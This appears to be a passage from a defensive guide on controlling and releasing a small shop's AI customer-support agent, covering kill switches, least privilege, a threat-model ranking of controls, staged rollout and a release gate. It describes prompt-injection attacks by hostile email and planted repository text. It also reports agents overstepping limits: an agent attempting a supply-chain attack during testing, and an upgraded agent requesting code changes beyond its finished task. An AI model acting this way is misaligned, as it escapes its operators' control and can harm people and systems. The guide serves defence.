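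The practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Several suit the shop with little change. The agencies recommend deciding in advance how to respond to defined scenarios, automating those responses, and building ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. They also recommend clear criteria for how serious an incident is, regular drills, and a channel through which outsiders can report problems. For the shop, that channel could be an address where a customer can report a strange reply and reach a person instead of the agent. Other practices include verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work, and checking and securing the monitors.

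Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance also warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The head of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had told Congress that leading developers do almost exactly that, because there is too much data for people to read. The shop produces little enough data for people to read, so an employee could read a few complete runs every week.

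Johnson adds that the agencies want executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. That makes sense for restarting the support agent, but waiting for the owner's permission to stop it at night could be expensive. CISA's December advice fits the shop better here, although it concerns intrusions by attackers' own agents. CISA urges organisations to authorise responses in advance, as Eddy reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (2026).

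The October document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The agencies count an injected prompt as an instruction, so the definition doesn't cover a hostile email that tricks the support agent into refunding a stranger. If the shop adopts this definition, it will have to handle that attack, the most likely one it faces, under its ordinary security plan. The definition does cover an agent that gets around a limit by itself. The agencies also define a near-miss, in which a control incident was a foreseeable risk but didn't happen. The shop should record injection attacks and control incidents in one list, because the stop procedure is the same and the cause often becomes clear only afterwards.

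## Deciding what must be in place before release

The shop would need months to build every control described so far before its agent could answer any email. It has to decide which controls must work on the first day, which can follow, and who may accept the gaps in the meantime. Published guidance is fairly consistent about what the controls are, but much less useful for deciding the order in which to build them.

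### What published baselines include

Ordinary business software already has a security baseline. In 2021 Google, Salesforce and several other companies published the Minimum Viable Secure Product checklist of basic controls that a buyer can ask a supplier to confirm, such as a yearly penetration test by outsiders. The checklist is useful because it is short and most items have a clear yes or no answer.

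Guidance for agents tends to be longer. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published in May 2026, recommends more than 100 practices. One of those partners, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), added interim advice in August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, the August advice is also meant for small organisations. OpenAI ends its guide with a seven-item checklist, and Clinton lists seven requirements for any agent's environment.

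The table compares these four documents, none of which is legally binding. "Required" means the document makes the control a prerequisite, a requirement or a checklist item, and "advised" means it only recommends the control. The NCSC column is based on Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, so "absent" there means the article doesn't mention the control.

| Control | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | NCSC, August | OpenAI | Clinton |
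|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Required | Advised | Required | Advised |
| Named owner | Required | Advised | Required | Advised |
| Only the access the task needs | Required | Advised | Required | Required |
| Identity the company can revoke | Advised | Advised | Required | Required |
| Access that expires | Required | Advised | Required | Absent |
| Independent check on consequential actions | Required | Advised | Required | Required |
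| Sandbox | Required | Advised for higher risk | Advised | Required |
| Limits on outbound traffic | Advised | Advised | Advised | Required |
| Checks on what the agent saves to memory | Absent | Absent | Advised | Absent |
| Review of third-party code | Required | Absent | Advised | Absent |
| Tests with hostile content | Advised | Absent | Required | Absent |
| Logs | Required | Advised | Required | Required |
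| A way to stop the agent | Advised | Advised | Required | Required |

Nine of the 13 controls appear in every column. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the NCSC helped write the six-agency guidance, and OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents. Memory is the most neglected subject. The six agencies recommend monitoring how an agent uses memory, but only OpenAI calls for someone to review what persists, so a team that followed any other column could release an agent whose stored memory nobody had checked.

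Canada's national AI safety institute has since published guidance on containing agents. The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes it as a playbook that organisations can adapt to their level of risk. Kervin (2026), in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*, reported on December 4 that it covers restricting agents' access and limiting the damage if something goes wrong. The other four documents also agree most on these two subjects.

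### Whether agents should do only low-risk work

The documents disagree most sharply about which tasks an agent should do at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering alternatives, such as dropping a repetitive process that has little value. The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), came out in July and still contained the rule after its September revision. Taken literally, the rule would prohibit using the support agent, because it reads customers' addresses and pays out money.

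Clinton argues that a security team can't keep agents out of a company by refusing them. Employees connect them anyway, leaving the team with no record of what the agents do and usually no way to switch them off. He is just as worried about approval without controls, because a company's first serious incident will set back everything else it wants to do with AI. He argues from experience rather than figures. At Anthropic, non-engineers built the compliance team's agents on an internal platform where the company could see them. He thinks most unsanctioned use starts because the approved route is slow. OpenAI also warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools. Both companies have a commercial reason to discourage refusal, but the claim is plausible given how people in offices respond to slow IT departments.

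How far the argument applies depends on what employees could do without permission. Nobody at the shop could quietly build an agent that issues refunds, since few people have the payment key. But an employee facing 100 emails could paste them into a personal chatbot account without the shop knowing. An approved agent that only writes drafts would remove most of the temptation to do this.

The dispute also depends on whether controls can make a sensitive task low-risk. Clinton thinks they can. At Anthropic, an internal agent writes more than half of the code that staff submit for review, and he considers this safe mainly because the agent works in temporary virtual machines without production keys and a human reviews every change. The agencies write partly for defence and critical infrastructure, where even a limited failure could cut off power. The agencies may be less strict in practice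 than their rule suggests, since the NCSC's August advice includes measures for higher-risk deployments.

The agencies' rule is the better default for a team with no controls yet. A company that can calculate the most its agent could lose, and can afford or reverse that loss, has a reasonable case for going further. That case is much weaker for harm that nobody can reverse, such as a leak of medical records.

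### An order for the work

The shop can rank its controls in four steps:

1. Remove abilities that the task doesn't need.
2. Enforce limits on the harm that the remaining abilities can do.
3. Make sure that staff can see what the agent does and stop it.
4. Reduce how often attacks succeed.

Removing abilities from the agent comes first because an ability it doesn't have needs no check, test or alert. This approach also has the most support in the literature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes least privilege its first principle and recommends tying permissions to the current task rather than to the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts limits on tools and actions at the top of its selected controls for a company deploying agents. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) analyses suggested defences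 for OpenClaw, a personal assistant. Least privilege was the most common, at 27% of suggestions, and isolation made up 17%. These percentages measure what people recommend, which may differ from what works.

None of these documents ranks enforced limits ahead of monitoring, so that order is an inference. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites". In May the NCSC gave monitoring and containment equal weight. It considers an agent not ready if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain the agent's actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

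Limits are useful because an agent can do harm faster than a person can stop it. In the invented drill from the previous section, the manager needed 16 minutes to switch off refunds. In that time, an agent without a daily limit would have paid out about £24,000 at one £50 refund every two seconds. Limits are much less useful against slow harm. An attacker who gets one false £10 refund a week will never reach a daily limit, and only somebody reading the logs is likely to notice.

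Reducing attack success comes last because it changes how often the shop loses money, and a determined attacker can keep trying. Published defences have a poor record against adaptive attackers. The contents list in Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) and the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are not ranked by importance, so neither list supports or refutes the order of the four steps. The Singapore list puts resilience to attack fifth, ahead of the ability to interrupt an agent at eighth, but it follows an agent's life from testing to operation. The ten practices follow an incident from preparation to reporting.

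The ranking has two sensible exceptions. If choosing a more robust model takes only a day, the shop should do it at the start, wherever it ranks. If the agent will send replies that nobody reads first, the shop should address the model's own resistance much earlier. Nobody seems to have compared teams that built their controls in different orders, so the ranking is based on arithmetic and on how individual defences have performed.

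### The case for testing first

A developer could reasonably object that this planning should wait until testers have attacked the agent. The IBM penetration testers found attack routes that the products' developers had not blocked, and a team that guesses which limits are missing may spend a week on the wrong one. Tests also catch controls that look finished but don't work, such as the network setting that let all traffic through.

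*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls it containment testing when testers take the place of the agent's model and try to break out of the agent's limits. At the shop, the script that makes hostile tool calls does this. It takes about a day to write, so the developer can run the test almost immediately. Nearly every forbidden call would succeed against the shop's first design, and the developer could use the list of successes to decide what to build.

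Running a live model before building any limits is more dangerous. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* describes a government-backed assessment in July 2026 that found 19 cases, across 10 evaluation runs, in which agents took autonomous actions involving real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack on an open-source project. The attempt failed and the researchers found no evidence of real harm. Because agents can take such actions even during tests, the *Securing AI testing environments* guidance treats a test as higher-risk if the agent has code execution, credentials or network access, or if the testers have weakened the model's safeguards.

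Testing first can also waste effort on tools that the shop is about to remove. The shop should remove what it can, build an isolated copy with fake data, and run the hostile script there before it builds any limits. The developer can then write the test for each limit before the limit itself. The planted-content and adaptive tests should come last, because they measure the finished agent.

### The support agent, with invented figures

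Suppose the shop keeps £60,000 with its payment provider and nobody looks at the account from Friday evening to Monday morning. In the first design, an attacker can reach the payment key through Python and take the whole balance. Through the refund tool, an attacker could take £40,000, the total of four days' allowances.

The shop is considering two controls. A refund check with a limit of £1,000 a day takes six days to build, and a sandbox for Python takes four. For simplicity, suppose the check and the payment key both stay on the harness's machine.

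| Controls in place | Attacker's best route | Most the attacker can take | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Python to the payment key | £60,000 | None |
| Refund check only | Python to the payment key | £60,000 | None |
| Sandbox only | Refund tool with its old limits | £40,000 | £20,000 |
| Both | Refund tool with the new limit | £4,000 | £56,000 |

A common way to prioritise controls is to divide each control's saving by the days of work it takes. The sandbox saves £5,000 per day of work. The refund check saves nothing on its own, because an attacker who can't get past it will use Python instead. Once the sandbox is running, the refund check saves £36,000, or £6,000 per day of work, but a manager who saw only the initial scores might cancel it. The shop should recalculate the scores after it finishes each control. If two controls work only together, it should score them as a pair,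 which in this case gives £5,600 per day of work.

The score also overrates filters, because it considers only one email and an attacker can send many. Suppose a filter that blocks half of all hostile emails takes a day to install. By this score, it halves the expected loss from an email, saving £30,000 for a day's work, and easily beats both other controls. But if each email has an independent 50% chance of getting through, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten will.

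Switching Python off has the best score, though it isn't on most lists of controls. It takes half a day and saves the same £20,000 as the sandbox, or £40,000 per day of work. Without Python, an employee has to open trade customers' spreadsheets, while a few lines of fixed code calculate the partial refunds. That seems well worth it for a first release, and the shop can build the sandbox when it wants Python back.

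The whole plan might then look like this:

| Work, in order | Days | Most an attacker could take over the weekend |
|---|---|---|
| None, the first design | 0 | £60,000 and every customer's records |
| Switch off Python and the notes, and limit the order lookup to the current customer | 2 | £40,000 and one customer's orders |
| Run the hostile script on an isolated copy | 1 | The same, but the shop now knows which limits are missing |
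| Build the refund check, the daily limit and the approval screen | 8 | £4,000 |
| Set up logs, alerts and a stop procedure, and hold a drill | 6 | £1,000, if somebody stops the agent on the first day |
| Scan the code, run the remaining tests and fix what they find | 6 | The same, but attacks succeed less often |

That is 23 working days, or just under five weeks for one developer. The first two days of work close the worst paths in the threat model. The last six are necessary because the figures higher in the table are only true if the controls work. They don't reduce the maximum loss themselves, so a hurried team will want to skip them.

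### Releasing in stages

Passing all the tests doesn't mean that the agent should get every customer and every power on the same morning. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and reducing them again after failures. Anthropic's default, according to Clinton, is to enable an agent for a small group, watch the records, and then expand. The support agent could go through four stages:

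| Stage | What the agent does without a person | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts, for two weeks | Looks up orders and writes drafts | Every task has a complete log, and employees accept most drafts |
| Proposed refunds, for four weeks | The same, with a person approving every refund | The policy check and the approver agree on lost parcels |
| Automatic refunds for one customer in ten | Refunds lost parcels up to £50 | A later review of at least 30 refunds finds no error |
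| All customers | The same, and runs Python once the sandbox passes its tests | None |

The shop should go back a stage if the agent completes a forbidden action or if records go missing. OpenAI recommends that a team write down credible abuse scenarios, what can influence the agent's decisions, and which actions need approval before each expansion. Somebody also has to explicitly approve the extra authority, since otherwise an agent can advance just because nobody objected.

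A pilot is good at finding ordinary mistakes but poor at finding attacks. If the agent would make ten automatic refunds a day for all customers, a pilot covering one customer in ten will produce about one a day. Even after thirty refunds without an error, the true error rate could be almost 10%, and there may have been no hostile email among the thirty requests. A pilot without incidents therefore can't replace the planted-content tests.

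### What should reopen the decision

An approval can go out of date even if nobody changes the agent's tools. After a model upgrade, Anthropic's incident-response agent asked another agent for a code change. Clinton and his team later read its logged reasoning, in which the agent had noted that its assigned work was finished and had considered fixing the problem itself. Both it and an agent with access to the code could post in the company's chat system, so permission to post there had always included the ability to ask for a code change, but the older model had never used that ability.

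Clinton judges that the worst possible result was a proposed code change containing a line from the production logs, and Anthropic now uses such requests routinely. But a team that simply repeated its original assessment on the day of the upgrade would probably have approved the agent again, because the agent had the same inputs, tools and logs as before. To find the risk, the team would have had to ask which other agents could read this one's messages and what those agents could do.

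A new model isn't among the changes that call for a new review in OpenAI's checklist, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners do include changes of model among the conditions under which a team should evaluate an agent. For the support agent, the shop should reopen the decision when:

- the provider or the shop changes the model
- the agent gains a tool, a permission or a new source of text
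- another agent becomes able to read what it writes
- the logs show a kind of action that the agent has never taken before
- an incident or a near-miss occurs
- six months have passed since the last review

After a model upgrade, the shop should repeat the relevant tests and then return the agent to the stage where a person approves every refund, perhaps for a week. During that week, an employee can look for sequences of tool calls that the old model never produced. The approvals take a few hours in total.

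### A one-page release gate

The release gate is a short list of yes-or-no conditions, modeled on the Minimum Viable Secure Product checklist. Someone other than the developer should check the evidence, and a person with the authority to accept any resulting loss should sign the completed list.

**Any "no" blocks release.**

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Named people own the agent, approve its access, monitor it, review incidents and can stop it | Names and phone numbers |
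| Every path from untrusted content to a consequential action has a check outside the model | A threat model with no "nothing" left in it |
| The agent has no ability that its task doesn't need | A reason beside each tool |
| The owner accepts the most it can lose in a day and the most records one task can expose | Two signed figures |
| Code outside the model checks every tool call and refuses by default | Every forbidden call in the hostile script fails |
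| A person or an independent record confirms each consequential action | The reviewer catches a fake request |
| The agent can't read any key worth stealing | A search of its files and settings finds none |
| A sandbox contains any code the agent runs | The acceptance tests pass, or the tool is off |
| Code outside the model checks every memory write | The two-session tests pass, or memory is off |
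| The code and its dependencies have no unresolved serious alert | A scan of the exact version for release |
| Hostile content causes no forbidden effect | Separate test results for each path |
| Every tool call leaves a record that the agent can't change | Somebody reconstructs one refund from the log |
| Staff can stop the agent and revoke its access | The time from a recent drill |

**These gaps can wait, with an owner and a date.** If the date passes, the shop switches off whatever the gap affects.

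| Gap | Protection until then | Owner | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penetration test by outsiders | A person approves every refund | Manager | Before automatic refunds begin |
| An outside service accepts only a permanent key | A proxy holds the key | Developer | Three months after release |
| The log has no hash chain | Separate storage that the harness can only add to | Developer | Three months after release |
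| Minor scanner warnings | None involves a dangerous operation | Developer | Next release |

**Other agents need different evidence.** A read-only agent can search and answer questions but can't change or send anything. A coding agent changes software. In OpenAI's example, a developer asks one to fix a bug, and the project contains instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The project's own rules should block both actions, even if the model follows the instructions.

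| Subject | Read-only agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Only documents that the person asking may open | Can propose changes but can't merge or deploy them |
| Approval | None for reading | A person reviews every change, with extra care for tests, packages and build settings |
| Sandbox | Needed only if it runs code | Contains the whole agent, including its file tools |
| Outbound traffic | Answers can't load outside images or carry data in links | A proxy allows approved package sites and blocks uploads to other people's accounts |
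| Memory | Usually off | Project notes pass the write check, and the agent can't edit instruction files |
| Largest loss | Everything it can read | Everything its credentials can reach, and any harmful change that a reviewer misses |
| Main test | A planted document tries to leak a decoy secret | Planted text asks for an unapproved package or a disabled test |
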